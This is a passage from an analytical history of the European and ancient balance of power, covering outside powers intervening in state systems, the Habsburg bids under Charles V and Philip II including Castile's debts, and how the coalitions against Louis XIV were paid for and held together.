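In the invented system, Arden and Dunmore together had 55 against 45 for Brill and Corva, so a newcomer with more than 10 could give Brill and Corva the advantage by joining them. Suppose the fighting leaves Arden and Dunmore with 25 and Brill and Corva with 35. Together, the local states then outweigh a newcomer of 30 by two to one, but a newcomer of 70 outweighs them all. Even a newcomer of 40 may be too strong, because the upper limit of 60 assumes that Brill and Corva would ally with the enemy they have just defeated. If they won't, the newcomer faces only their 35.

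Brill and Corva also have to guess N in advance. Distance reduces N, but it can rise quickly once the newcomer has bases, reinforcements and local recruits.

### Dehio and the powers on Europe's edges

The German historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe escaped hegemony because powers on its edges always supported the coalitions against Spain, France and Germany, which allowed the coalitions to win. His book *The Precarious Balance* (Dehio 1965; first published in German in 1948) covers four centuries of European power struggles. In passages that the essay *Ludwig Dehio* (1988) quotes, he says that western sea powers brought in the wealth of other continents and Russia the resources of Eurasia. The coalitions could always add "new weights, taken from the fringes of Europe and from the world beyond".

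These rescues left the continental states weaker relative to the powers that had helped them. While the continental states exhausted one another, the powers on the edges expanded elsewhere, and Russia also took territory in eastern Europe. In 1917 the United States joined the war against Germany, and Dehio saw this as the first time that Europe could not overcome such a threat by itself. By 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union had become more powerful than the states they had helped to save.

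Some of this intervention was balancing, as Britain's wars on the continent usually were. Dehio thought the Americans had a real strategic interest in preventing a single power from uniting Europe, although German submarine attacks were the immediate reason for their entry in 1917. But a continent-sized power lay beyond the reach of German armies because of geography, not because any European government had arranged it. Governments could only decide whether to call on that power for help.

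Geography doesn't always favour the defenders. In China, Qin was on the edge of the system and conquered the other states. Outside wealth helped both sides in Europe, since American silver paid for many of Philip II's soldiers. Britain had belonged to the European system from the start, so its wars are better evidence for the importance of outside resources than for the effect of new members. Dehio's thesis is most convincing for the twentieth century, when one of the decisive powers was a latecomer. Dehio was German and wanted to explain his country's disaster by the pressures of the state system rather than by national character alone, so he had a reason to stress a pattern common to Spain, France and Germany.

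After 1945, two great powers balanced each other while smaller states such as Poland and Hungary lost control of their foreign policy. A similar pattern had existed when Egypt and Mitanni divided the Near East.

The Italian states of Milan, Venice, Florence, the papacy and Naples had kept a rough balance for forty years when Charles VIII of France marched on Naples in 1494, encouraged by Ludovico Sforza, the ruler of Milan. Spain then intervened against France. A French army drove Sforza out of Milan in 1499, and by 1559 Spain held both Milan and Naples. France and Spain had checked each other for decades, but their rivalry did not keep Milan or Naples independent.

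### The Greek appeal to Rome

For much of the third century BCE, three kingdoms from Alexander's former empire held one another in check: Macedon, Ptolemaic Egypt, and the Seleucid kingdom, centred on Syria. Eckstein (2009), in *The Diplomacy of Intervention in the Middle Republic*, traces the crisis of 201 to the collapse of Egypt. The Egyptian government lost much of its countryside and revenue to a huge native rebellion. When Ptolemy IV died, his heir was five years old, and coups and riots followed in Alexandria. Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III then reportedly agreed to destroy the Ptolemaic state and share its resources.

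Some historians think the Greek envoys, who had an obvious motive, exaggerated or invented this pact. Eckstein considers it real, partly because of a newly discovered inscription and partly because the frightened states behaved so unusually. Rhodes and Pergamum, bitter rivals, allied against Philip, and in the autumn of 201 both sent envoys to Rome, as did Athens and Egypt. The exact terms of the pact matter less than the simultaneous expansion of both kings.

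The Greeks had reason to be wary of Rome. In 217, according to the Greek historian Polybius, a speaker named Agelaus had urged them to settle their quarrels, because whoever won the war between Rome and Carthage would not stop at Italy and Sicily. Ten years later a Rhodian envoy publicly denounced Rome's conduct in an earlier war against Philip. Eckstein thinks the four governments knew that Roman help might lead to Roman hegemony. They took the risk because the kings were closer than Rome, which was across the Adriatic.

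Rome was in poor condition for another war. Hannibal had spent fifteen years in Italy, and Celtic tribes were attacking in the north. According to the surviving summaries of Livy, the Roman historian, the number of adult male citizens fell by about a fifth, from about 270,000 before the war with Hannibal to below 220,000 near its end. Eckstein puts the loss at a third, and the exact numbers are unreliable. When the Senate proposed to threaten Philip with war, the citizens' assembly rejected the motion overwhelmingly. The consul Publius Sulpicius Galba then argued, in a speech that Livy largely composed, that Romans could fight Philip in Macedonia now or in Italy later. The assembly approved the motion in a second vote.

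Historians disagree about why the Senate insisted. William Harris and others think that Roman aristocrats needed regular wars for glory and plunder, and that the embassies were merely an excuse. Eckstein (2008), in *Rome Enters the Greek East*, replies that Rome's rivals were just as warlike, and that twelve of the first fourteen Seleucid kings died in battle or on campaign. He thinks the senators were mainly afraid. The best evidence for this is that the new war delayed the repayment of loans that citizens had made to the state in 210, and Eckstein points out that most of the lenders were senators. This doesn't rule out ambition, because lenders may accept a delay if they expect a profitable victory. Rome later took an indemnity of 15,000 talents of silver from Antiochus, but nobody could have counted on that in 200.

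If Eckstein is right about the senators' fears, Rome entered the war to balance against two potential hegemons, but its success still produced a hegemony.

Rome did not take over at once. It defeated Philip in 197, declared the Greek cities free in 196 and withdrew its troops in 194. An observer that year could have concluded that Rome had restored a balance. Then the Aetolian League, a Greek confederation that resented its share of the gains from the war, invited Antiochus into Greece. Rome defeated him and in 188 made him give up most of his territory in Anatolia, which it divided mainly between Pergamum and Rhodes. Eckstein dates the new hierarchy from that settlement.

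In 168 BC Rome destroyed the Macedonian monarchy, and a Roman envoy ordered Antiochus IV to abandon his invasion of Egypt. The envoy drew a circle in the sand around the king and demanded an answer before he stepped out of it. The king obeyed. This is about as clear an example of hegemony in Doyle's sense as the ancient sources offer. Egypt now had the protection it had asked for in 201. But Rhodes had annoyed the Senate by offering to mediate in the Third Macedonian War, and it soon lost the mainland territory that Rome had given it.

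### Citizens and allies

If Rome's rivals were equally warlike, militarism can't explain why Rome won. Rome's larger supply of soldiers explains more. Polybius wrote that in 225 BCE Rome and its Italian allies could call on more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry. Romans and Campanians, who had a form of Roman citizenship, made up about 250,000 of the infantry and 23,000 of the cavalry. Historians suspect that Polybius counted some soldiers twice, and his total includes all men fit to serve, not just those under arms. But by Hannibal's own figures, he reached Italy with only about 26,000 men.

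Rome had built this reserve by how it treated defeated Italians. It often took some of their land, but it usually left them their local government and demanded troops instead of tribute. The allies shared the plunder of the next war, which gave them a reason to stay in the alliance, and Rome did not have to pay for garrisons. Rome also gave some communities citizenship, with or without the vote.

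Rome also made citizens of many freed slaves. In a letter of about 214 BCE, Philip V told the Greek city of Larissa to enrol more citizens and cited the example of the Romans, who he said had enlarged their country by admitting freed slaves and founding colonies. But a few new citizens in one city could not close the gap with Rome.

The reserve made Rome very hard to defeat in a war. According to a count that Eckstein cites, Roman armies suffered about ninety major defeats under the Republic. After the worst of them, at Cannae in 216 BCE, much of southern Italy went over to Hannibal, but most of the allies in central Italy did not, and Rome kept raising legions. Between 230 and 188 BCE, about 13% of Roman men served in the army each year.

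Deudney (2007), in *'A Republic for Expansion'*, connects Rome's empire with its republican constitution. The title comes from Machiavelli, who contrasted Rome with Sparta and Venice. Sparta kept foreigners out and Venice did not use its common people in war, so both were stable but limited in strength. Rome armed its common people and admitted newcomers, which gave it a huge citizen army but also constant political conflict. Its alliance differed from the confederations that Deudney thinks could protect small republics, because Rome commanded all the other members. The constitution helped Rome win its empire but did not survive it, and Deudney notes that the American founders treated its collapse as a problem to solve.

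Rome's willingness to share citizenship and plunder probably mattered more than its republican constitution. Carthage also had a republican constitution that Polybius admired, but it relied heavily on mercenaries and lost to Rome.

### Tlaxcala and the Spaniards

In 1519 Tlaxcala was one of the few states in central Mexico that the Aztecs had not subdued. The Aztec empire, an alliance of three cities led by Tenochtitlan, surrounded it and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. When Hernán Cortés arrived with a few hundred Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans fought him for about two weeks, failed to destroy his force and then became his allies.

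The Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect to be the senior partner in their alliance with Cortés, and in 1520 they had a chance to leave it. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, killing hundreds of his men, and he retreated to Tlaxcala. Aztec envoys offered the Tlaxcalans an alliance against him. Some Tlaxcalan leaders wanted to accept, but the others prevailed. When Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, fewer than a thousand Spaniards were fighting beside tens of thousands of local allies.

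The size of the first landing was a poor guide to Spanish strength because ships kept bringing more soldiers and settlers. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed many of the Aztecs and their enemies. In the inequality, N rose while T′ and C′ both collapsed. Tlaxcala kept its local government and won some privileges, but it became subject to the Spanish crown.

Unlike the Greeks, Tlaxcala had little balance left to preserve, because the Aztecs already dominated most of the region. The evidence is also partisan. Cortés was writing to justify an expedition that had exceeded his orders. The Tlaxcalans' own pictorial history, made in about 1550 when they were presenting themselves to the crown as loyal allies, leaves out their early battles with the Spaniards.

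### Comparing the newcomers

| Newcomer | Strength on arrival | Distance | Apparent aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medes against Assyria, 614 BCE | Probably similar to Babylonia's | Neighbouring | Unclear | Four main powers for about sixty years |
| Rome in Greece, 200 BCE | Greater than either king's | Across the Adriatic | Security, perhaps also conquest | Brief balance, then Roman hegemony |
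| France and Spain in Italy, from 1494 | Greater than any Italian state's | France next door, Spain overseas | Territory | Spanish predominance |
| Spaniards in Mexico, 1519 | Tiny, then growing | Across the Atlantic | Wealth and conquest | Spanish rule |
| United States in Europe, 1917 | World's largest economy | Across the Atlantic | Defeat of Germany | American troops went home |

An outside power's distance from a system is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether it will take the system over. Spain and the United States both sent forces across the Atlantic, but Spain conquered the states it reached while the United States restored a balance. The Medes bordered Assyria and did not take over the Near East. Intentions mattered more in 1917, when the Americans wanted no European territory, but intentions can change. Rome withdrew its troops from Greece in 194 BC and sent them back two years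 later, when Antiochus crossed into Greece.

The inequality fits these cases fairly well. Babylonia remained strong enough to stand beside the Medes, whereas Rome had broken both of the kings who might have led a coalition against it. But such a rule is easy to fit to five cases whose outcomes are already known. The table also leaves out appeals that brought no help. Gelon sent nothing to the Greeks in 480, Rome refused Tunis's request for protection against Carthage in 240, and Egypt gave Athens only vague answers in 201. A list of interventions therefore can't show how often an outside power rescues a threatened system.

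## Why the Habsburg bids of Charles V and Philip II fell short

In 1516 Charles of Habsburg, who already ruled the Low Countries, inherited Spain, which had fought France for Milan and Naples. Within three years he also held Austria and had been elected Holy Roman Emperor, which made him overlord of Germany's princes. Many Europeans feared that he, and later his son Philip II of Spain, would dominate the continent. Yet when Philip died in 1598, France and England were independent, the northern Netherlands had broken away, and another branch of the family ruled Austria.

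### What universal monarchy meant

In medieval political thought, a universal monarch had authority over all other Christian rulers but did not have to govern their kingdoms himself. The emperor was the usual candidate. Dante, who defended the idea in the early fourteenth century, wanted a supreme judge to settle quarrels between kings. On Watson's scale this is closer to suzerainty than to empire. Charles's chancellor, Mercurino di Gattinara, told him in 1519 that God had set him on the path to a world monarchy. Charles's enemies used the same phrase to accuse him of planning to conquer Europe, and in 1536 he denied the charge in front of the pope.

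The Habsburgs claimed that they were only defending lands they had acquired by inheritance or other lawful means (Tracy 2025, *Europe Facing East in the Age of Ottoman Power*). French kings replied that Habsburg ambition had forced them to ally with the Ottoman sultan. Some of Charles's decisions fit the Habsburg account. He gave the Austrian lands to his brother Ferdinand in 1521 and divided the rest of his power when he abdicated, which a ruler determined to unite Europe would probably not have done.

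But defending an inheritance could involve a lot of expansion. Charles claimed Burgundy, which France had held since before he was born. Philip claimed Portugal through his mother and sent an army to enforce the claim in 1580. In the 1590s he tried to put his daughter on the French throne, which could have made France, his main rival, dependent on him.

If neither Charles V nor Philip II was trying to dominate Europe, neither belongs on a list of failed bids for hegemony, and Europe has a shorter record of resisting such bids. Their rivals could not be sure of their aims at the time, however, and had to consider what the Habsburgs might do as well as what they said they wanted.

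### Power without conquest

Charles owed his position to marriages and deaths. His grandfather Maximilian married the heiress to the Low Countries, and their son, Charles's father, married Joanna, a daughter of Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile. Joanna became heir to Spain only because her older brother and sister died unexpectedly. Charles therefore inherited Castile and Aragon, along with Naples, Sicily and Spain's American possessions, and his lands surrounded France on three sides.

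Balancing is harder against growth by inheritance than against conquest, because there is no victim for other states to help. To prevent the union, a French king would have had to oppose Joanna's wedding in 1496, when it seemed unlikely to unite anything. The imperial title was an exception, because Germany's seven electors could have given it to someone else. Francis I of France stood against Charles in 1519 and lost, partly because Charles borrowed huge sums from the Fugger bank to pay the electors. When war between them began in 1521, Charles already had nearly all the lands that made him dangerous.

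Inheriting a country gave a ruler more legitimacy than conquering it. But he also inherited the country's existing bargains with its ruler, which limited how he could use it.

### Separate realms with separate privileges

Historians use the term "composite state" for a group of countries that share a ruler but keep their own laws, taxes and institutions. Nexon (2009), in *The Struggle for Power in Early Modern Europe*, argues that most of Europe's large states were composite states. Each part had its own contract with the ruler, and local nobles and town leaders defended their rights under it. They also did much of the governing, since the ruler had few officials of his own.

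In Castile, the crown needed the approval of the Cortes, an assembly representing eighteen cities, for sales taxes and direct taxes. These taxes produced 43% of the crown's revenue between 1555 and 1596, according to Drelichman and Voth's *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II* (2010). The Cortes could delay a request for years or demand concessions in return for its approval. That approval did not bind Aragon, which had its own Cortes, and neither assembly had any authority in the Low Countries.

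The realms also had different enemies. An Ottoman army besieged Vienna in 1529, but Charles was in Italy fighting allies of France. He wrote to Ferdinand that keeping the French out of Italy was more important than saving Vienna. Austria's resources were modest. Tracy puts Ferdinand's ordinary revenue at about two million Venetian ducats, while the sultan collected ten million in the 1527 fiscal year.

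Division gave the ruler one great advantage by keeping revolts local. Many Castilian towns rebelled in the Comuneros revolt of 1520 while a separate uprising was under way in Valencia, but the rebels never joined forces. Nexon explains that subjects in different realms had little reason or ability to coordinate. Their ruler could also play classes against each other, for example by exempting nobles from a burden to keep them loyal while the towns revolted. Composite states usually faced widespread revolt only after a general shock such as famine, during a disputed succession, or when a ruler demanded too much everywhere at once.

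### Charles's enemies, separately and together

Charles's army captured Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525. Francis promised to give up Burgundy in exchange for his freedom, then broke the promise once home. In May 1526 he formed the League of Cognac with the pope, Venice, Florence and the duke of Milan. This was the balancing Waltz would expect, because Italian governments that had recently feared France now joined it against a stronger power. But the League lost. In 1527 Charles's unpaid German and Spanish soldiers sacked Rome, and by 1529 both the pope and France had made peace. The following year the pope crowned Charles emperor.

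France's understanding with the Ottomans lasted longer. Tracy dates the alliance to 1526, though many historians prefer 1536, when the two governments negotiated more formal terms. The allies seldom fought side by side, and the joint siege of Nice in 1543 was an exception, but Ottoman attacks in Hungary and the Mediterranean drew away Habsburg money and troops. It is debatable whether the sultan was balancing against the Habsburgs, since he was conquering Hungary for himself. By Tracy's figures, he had about 25 million subjects in 1566, roughly four times as many as Ferdinand's lands had in the 1550s. If the Ottoman empire counts as part of the European system, it is reasonable to ask whether the Ottomans, rather than the Habsburgs, were the potential hegemon.

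Charles also faced opposition inside the empire. Leading Protestant princes and cities formed the Schmalkaldic League in 1531 for protection against a Catholic attack. Protestants worried that if the Diet, the empire's assembly, funded an army against the Ottomans, the Habsburgs might use that army in Germany. Ferdinand avoided calling a Diet from 1532 to 1542, although he badly needed its help in Hungary.

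By 1546 Charles had made peace with France and a truce with the sultan, so he could concentrate on Germany. He announced that he was punishing the rulers of Hesse and Saxony for attacking the Duke of Brunswick. He wrote to his sister that this pretext would not hide the religious purpose for long but would divide his opponents in the meantime. Nexon takes this as an admission that the public reason was a cover, though he notes that the historian Konrad Repgen reads the letter differently. The plan worked. Maurice of Saxony, a Protestant prince who wanted his cousin's lands and title, fought for Charles, who defeated and captured the cousin at Mühlberg in April 1547.

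Charles then tried to settle Germany's religious divisions himself at the Diet of Augsburg. The resulting Interim of 1548 alarmed Protestants, who formed a new alliance against him. Maurice changed sides again, and Henry II of France paid the rebels in return for the right to occupy Metz, Toul and Verdun. When they attacked in 1552, Charles had few troops nearby and fled over the Alps from Innsbruck. He failed to retake Metz that winter. Ferdinand negotiated with the princes and in 1555 concluded the Peace of Augsburg, which accepted Lutheran states within the empire. Charles abdicated soon afterwards, leaving Spain, Italy and the Low Countries to Philip and the imperial title to Ferdinand.

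Charles won in 1547, when he faced only the German princes, and lost in 1552, when they had French money and a French army in the field. Because the alliance that beat him was partly domestic, a count of great-power coalitions would include France's war against him but omit Maurice of Saxony, whose change of sides did the most immediate damage.

### Philip's wars in the Netherlands, England and France

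Philip had no authority in Germany, but he had a growing income from American silver. Disputes over taxes and religion in the Low Countries turned into a full-scale revolt after 1567, when Philip's governor, the Duke of Alba, tried to suppress the unrest by force. At the same time, Philip was helping to pay for a war against the Ottomans in the Mediterranean, where his fleet and its allies won at Lepanto in 1571.

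In 1574 Philip asked the Cortes of Castile to triple the sales taxes. While it delayed, he ran out of money, and in September 1575 he stopped paying his bankers. The next year his soldiers in the Netherlands mutinied and sacked Antwerp, a city that had remained loyal. Provinces that had been on opposite sides united to drive the Spanish troops out of much of the country.

Philip's armies recovered Antwerp in 1585. That year Elizabeth I of England openly sent troops to help the Dutch, and Philip decided to invade England. His Armada of 1588 was supposed to escort the army in the Netherlands across the Channel, but the fleet and army never met. English attacks and storms destroyed many of the ships. Drelichman and Voth estimate that outfitting the fleet cost about ten million ducats. By their own figures for the period, this was closer to one year's revenue than to the two years' revenue they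 state.

Philip then sent the same army into France to stop the Protestant Henry of Navarre from becoming king, and the Dutch retook several towns while it was away. Henry became a Catholic in 1593, secured most of his kingdom and declared war on Spain in 1595. England and the Dutch allied with him in 1596, and Philip stopped paying his creditors again that year. France made a separate peace with Spain in 1598, as members of coalitions against Qin had often done.

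The timing of foreign intervention suggests that coalitions were not the main reason Philip failed. France, his most obvious rival, was divided by civil war for most of his reign. England did not send an army against him until 1585, nearly twenty years after Alba reached the Netherlands. By then the rebels had held out in Holland and Zeeland for more than a decade. English help probably did more to keep the revolt alive after 1585 than to prevent an earlier Spanish victory.

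### Whether the money ran out

Philip borrowed mainly through *juros* and *asientos*. *Juros* were long-term bonds that paid about 7% a year from a particular tax. *Asientos* were short-term loans, typically at about 14%, from bankers who could deliver money to an army abroad. Philip stopped payments on the short-term loans in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596, but never on the *juros*. In 1575 he owed the bankers 14.6 million ducats, and they eventually recovered 62% on average. The 1596 stop involved 7 million ducats, of which they recovered 80%.

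Hui counts such loans among the self-weakening expedients that kept France and the Habsburgs from defeating each other. Rulers borrowed because soldiers expected pay every month, while taxes came in slowly through the year. She quotes the historian Paul Kennedy, who compared the two sides to exhausted boxers.

Drelichman and Voth reached a more favourable view of Castile's finances after examining all 416 asientos signed between 1566 and 1596. Earlier historians had relied on the amounts on the first page of each contract, but about a fifth of that money was transfers and currency exchange rather than borrowing. The corrected accounts give these yearly averages, in millions of ducats:

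| | 1566–74 | 1575–84 | 1585–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| Military spending | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Other spending | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Interest and repayments | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Surplus or deficit | −1.9 | +0.8 | −2.7 |
| Outstanding debt | 30.4 | 37.4 | 54.1 |
| Debt in years of revenue | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Debt grew, but revenue grew at about the same rate. The Cortes doubled the sales taxes in 1575 and later approved new excises, and by 1596 silver from America provided a quarter of the crown's income. To judge whether a government can carry its debt, Drelichman and Voth use the formula

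D* = PS / (r − g)

Over the whole period, Castile's primary surplus, the share of revenue left after all spending except debt payments, was 31.5%. The interest rate on its debt was 9.4%, and revenue grew by about 3.4% a year. Dividing the surplus by the difference between these two rates gives a sustainable debt of about 5.2 years' revenue, and Castile's actual debts averaged 5.5. These figures suggest that Philip II was not insolvent and that his payment stops reflected temporary shortages of cash, often after a fall in silver shipments.

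This is good evidence that Philip was not bankrupt in the ordinary sense, but the average depends heavily on the quieter middle decade. For 1584 to 1596, the same formula gives a sustainable debt of only about 3.7 years' revenue, well below the actual level. Castile could afford its debts over a reign that included a long lull, but it couldn't have gone on fighting indefinitely at the rate of the 1590s. In an earlier version of their study, Drelichman and Voth wrote that the finances "deteriorated for good" after the Armada, but in the published article they call the deterioration mild.

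A solvent borrower could also lose a war by running short of cash. The payment stop of 1575 made it harder to pay the soldiers in the Netherlands, and Philip lost much of the country because they mutinied. This supports Hui's account in one respect, because borrowing left the army dependent on bankers at a critical moment. Interest and repayments took 60% of revenue in the first period and 49% in the last, which also fits her claim that loans used up future income. Her broader claim that expedients prevented states from increasing their revenue fits Castile less well.

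Philip's debt may also have been a result of defeat rather than its cause. The army in the Netherlands took more than half of Castile's military spending from 1566 to 1596. Drelichman and Voth calculate that if the Armada had brought victory there, Philip could have ended his reign owing 39 million ducats instead of 66 million. The calculation assumes that he would then have fought less, which is doubtful because he entered the French civil war two years after losing the Armada.

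Their accounts also begin in 1566, so they offer little evidence about Charles V. Philip first stopped payments only a year after he took the throne, on debts largely inherited from his father's wars. Fiscal exhaustion may therefore explain Charles's retreat better than Philip's.

### Religion and the limits on rulers

Nexon thinks the Reformation made revolts against the Habsburgs much more dangerous. He accepts that foreign balancing and overextension also played a part, but thinks political scientists who attribute the Habsburg failure to them have overlooked why the dynasty's subjects became so difficult to control. Shared religious beliefs connected nobles with townspeople and one province with another, so a tax dispute could spread across the divisions that normally contained it, and they gave rebels allies abroad. A ruler could no longer easily present himself as a good Catholic to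 some subjects and a tolerant prince to others, and compromise became harder when people thought their salvation was at stake.

The revolts under Charles and Philip give this argument some support. Religious differences mattered little to the Comuneros, whom Charles defeated within about a year, whereas the Dutch revolt outlasted Philip. But Holland and Zeeland also had water defences and access to the sea, which the Castilian towns lacked. Nexon accepts that religious conflict was neither necessary nor sufficient for a major revolt. Catalonia and Portugal both rebelled against the Habsburgs in 1640 for reasons that had little to do with religion, and Portugal regained its independence.

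Religious conflict also weakened the Habsburgs' rivals. It nearly destroyed the French monarchy between 1562 and 1598 and gave Philip a chance to intervene in France. The Reformation removed the main foreign obstacle to Spanish power for a generation, but it created an internal one in the Netherlands. Its overall effect on the European balance of power is less clear than its effect on Habsburg lands.

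*Why Europe Avoided Hegemony*, a 2014 article by the political scientist Jørgen Møller, addresses the same problem, and his work on medieval institutions suggests an answer that does not depend on the Reformation. In *The Medieval Roots of Democracy*, he argues that rulers already faced strong constraints when large-scale state-building began after the military changes of the sixteenth century. Rulers could raise money through existing assemblies, but those assemblies could also check them. Philip's dealings with the Cortes fit this description well. The Cortes doubled his sales taxes, but too late to prevent the payment stop of 1575, and in 1590 it demanded some control over spending before it would approve the new excises.

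Many of the Habsburgs' opponents faced similar constraints, so these alone cannot explain why the strongest dynasty failed to dominate the others. But the constraints may have favoured defenders, because a would-be hegemon had to persuade taxpayers in one country to pay for wars in another, whereas the Dutch were paying to defend themselves. Between 1600 and 1650, the Dutch provinces raised an average of 2.6 million ducats a year in taxes, nearly a quarter of what Philip had collected from a far larger population in his last year. Dutch assemblies seem to have made it easier to pay for a war that taxpayers supported.

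The medieval assemblies in Møller's explanation cannot account for how quickly Charles's position changed between his victory at Mühlberg and his flight from Innsbruck, because they existed at both times. They better explain why even his victories brought him little lasting control. Møller has also warned that research on medieval parliaments, including some of his own, tends to read history backward from what came later. In 1548 an observer who knew about the Cortes, the Diet and the German princes' privileges could still have expected Charles to prevail.

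## How coalitions against Louis XIV were paid for and held together

Louis XIV, who took charge of the French government in 1661, had advantages that Charles V lacked. His lands formed a single block, and he could tax much of France without an assembly's approval. Because he faced fewer obstacles inside his kingdom, limiting his power depended more on whether other states resisted him. In 1672 the Dutch Republic faced him with hardly any allies. By the end of 1703 he was at war with Austria, England, the Dutch, Portugal, Savoy and most of the German princes.

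### The Dutch War

In 1668 England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden allied to stop Louis from conquering the Spanish Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium and Luxembourg. Louis then bought off Sweden and England, whose king, Charles II, accepted a subsidy of about £225,000 a year in wartime. When Louis invaded the Dutch Republic in 1672 with about 120,000 men, the English attacked by sea, and the rulers of Münster and Cologne joined the invasion by land. The French occupied three of the seven Dutch provinces within weeks. The Dutch saved Holland by flooding the land in front of it, and they made the 21-year-old William of Orange their stadtholder, or chief political and military leader.

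Emperor Leopold I, Spain and the duke of Lorraine allied with the Dutch in 1673. England left the war early in 1674, when Parliament would not pay for it. Storrs (2025), in *The English Response to the Accession of Philip V in Spain*, gives much of the credit for England's withdrawal to the Spanish court, which interfered in English politics to bring it about. Brandenburg and Denmark also joined the fight against France and Sweden.

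Louis ended the war by dividing his opponents. He offered the Dutch all their territory and lower tariffs, and they made peace in August 1678. The Dutch had been paying several of their allies, who could not continue for long without them. Spain gave up Franche-Comté and several towns a month later, and Leopold settled in 1679.

### William III and the two sea powers

Louis kept his neighbours apart in peacetime too. According to the encyclopedia article *Grand Alliance (League of Augsburg)*, he paid subsidies to Bavaria, the Palatinate, Cologne and Brandenburg. He also took Strasbourg and Luxembourg, and special French courts approved his claims to such places. Leopold temporarily accepted these gains in 1684 because an Ottoman army had reached Vienna the year before.

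Louis's position began to weaken in 1685, when he ended toleration for French Protestants. At least 200,000 left the country, and Brandenburg made a treaty with the Dutch. Leopold was also starting to win his war against the Ottomans. In 1688 Louis invaded the Rhineland, partly to put his own candidate in charge of Cologne and partly to encourage the Ottomans to keep fighting. Thompson (2013) considers the invasion a mistake, because the French army destroyed German towns, which turned the princes against Louis.

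With the French busy on the Rhine, William could risk taking Dutch troops across the North Sea. James II of England fled, and in 1689 Parliament made William and his wife Mary joint rulers. William, who had opposed Louis since 1672, now directed the foreign policy of both leading sea powers. In May 1689 he allied the Dutch with Leopold, and he later signed as king of England. Spain and Savoy joined in 1690.

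William's invasion was a form of balancing, since he wanted English money and ships for the war against France. But its success depended on James's unpopularity in England, which had much more to do with religion and the powers of the crown than with France's strength.

### How the allies paid for the war

The historian John Lynn estimates that the French army had about 253,000 men at its height in the Dutch War, 340,000 in the Nine Years' War and 255,000 in the War of the Spanish Succession. No single opponent could match that on land. England contributed money as well as soldiers, as these averages from John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* show:

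| | Nine Years' War | War of the Spanish Succession |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in English pay | 76,000 | 93,000 |
| Sailors | 40,000 | 43,000 |
| Yearly spending | £5.5 million | £7.1 million |
| Yearly tax revenue | £3.6 million | £5.4 million |
| Government debt at the end | £16.7 million | £36.2 million |

Borrowing covered most of the gap between spending and taxes. In 1694, for example, the founders of the Bank of England lent the English government £1.2 million at 8%. Parliament set aside duties on shipping and alcohol to pay the Bank £100,000 a year, including a management fee. The government could therefore spend twelve years' worth of those payments at once. Lenders trusted this arrangement more than a king's personal promise because Parliament had guaranteed the interest.

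England's system of public credit nearly failed at the start. Waddell's *The Economic Crisis of the 1690s in England* (2022) describes how the Nine Years' War doubled the tax burden, and how a currency crisis in 1695–97 halted much domestic trade and caused a run on the new Bank of England. Storrs thinks the crisis threatened England's ability to go on fighting. Public credit therefore explains the length of the War of the Spanish Succession better than that of the Nine Years' War, which ended in 1697 partly because money was short.

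Much of the money paid for foreign soldiers. In 1702 England promised 40,000 men for the Low Countries, of whom 18,000 were British, while the Dutch provided about 100,000. England's share of the subsidy to Savoy was £160,000 a year, and its subsidies to all its allies came to roughly £7 million over the war.

Such payments could offset a conqueror's bribes. In the model of three threatened states, a bribe of land worth 3 raises the reliability a state needs from its partner from 40% to 70%. A subsidy that covers 3 of the cost of fighting lowers it back to 40%. Because subsidies came in instalments, an ally that left the war would also lose the remaining payments.

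Hui counts borrowing and hiring mercenaries among the expedients that weaken a state, yet England and the Dutch did both and outlasted Louis. The terms of the debt probably mattered more than the fact of borrowing. Austria relied on individual financiers, and when one of the most important, Samuel Oppenheimer, died in 1703, the treasury could repay only about half of the 11 million florins he had advanced over two years. Leopold then depended on Anglo-Dutch money, which the lenders used to press him for concessions to Hungarian rebels. Despite their good credit, the Dutch had to suspend interest payments from their central treasury in 1715, and the republic never recovered its earlier rank among the great powers.

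### What the allies promised each other

The allies put their war aims in writing. A separate article of the 1689 treaty promised the Spanish succession to Leopold's family. The London collection *A collection of several treaties, &c. since the late revolution* printed the article in 1701. By then the succession had become urgent, because Charles II of Spain had died childless in November 1700 and left all his lands to Louis's grandson, who became Philip V.

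In September 1701 Leopold, England and the Dutch agreed on more limited aims. They would seek compensation for Leopold and security for their own lands and trade. They would also try to recover the Spanish Netherlands as a barrier between France and the Dutch, and to win Milan, Naples and Sicily for Leopold, according to *Treaty of Alliance Between the Emperor and the Maritime Powers*. At this stage Philip could have kept Spain itself.

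Other rulers joined on terms of their own:

| Ruler | Date | What he wanted for joining |
|---|---|---|
| Victor Amadeus of Savoy | 1690 | Recognition as a sovereign and the return of land taken by France |
| Ernest Augustus of Hanover | 1692 | The rank of elector |
| Frederick of Brandenburg | 1701 | The right to call himself king in Prussia |
| Victor Amadeus again, after siding with France | 1703 | Land from Milan |
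| Pedro II of Portugal | 1703 | A promise to remove Philip from Spain |

Ernest Augustus bargained hardest. He hired out regiments to the alliance for large subsidies, listened to French offers of money for his neutrality, and withdrew some of his troops in 1691 when Leopold was slow to grant the title. Thompson concludes that even second-rank states could extract concessions because there was a competitive market for soldiers. The rulers of Wolfenbüttel and Gotha had less choice. When they hesitated to support Leopold, Hanoverian and Prussian troops appeared on their borders, and the allies asked to hire the two rulers' regiments.

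The allies also promised not to make peace separately. According to Macaulay's *The History of England*, England and the Dutch agreed in 1689 to make peace only by mutual consent. One Dutch negotiator feared his countrymen would one day call him a traitor for conceding so much. But nobody could enforce such a promise. In 1696 Louis offered Victor Amadeus, the Duke of Savoy, the fortress of Pinerolo, and Savoy left the war. That freed French troops in Italy to fight elsewhere, and William decided to settle. Once Louis had agreed to recognise him as king, William did little for Leopold's claim to Spain. Leopold could not fight on without English and Dutch subsidies, so he signed too.

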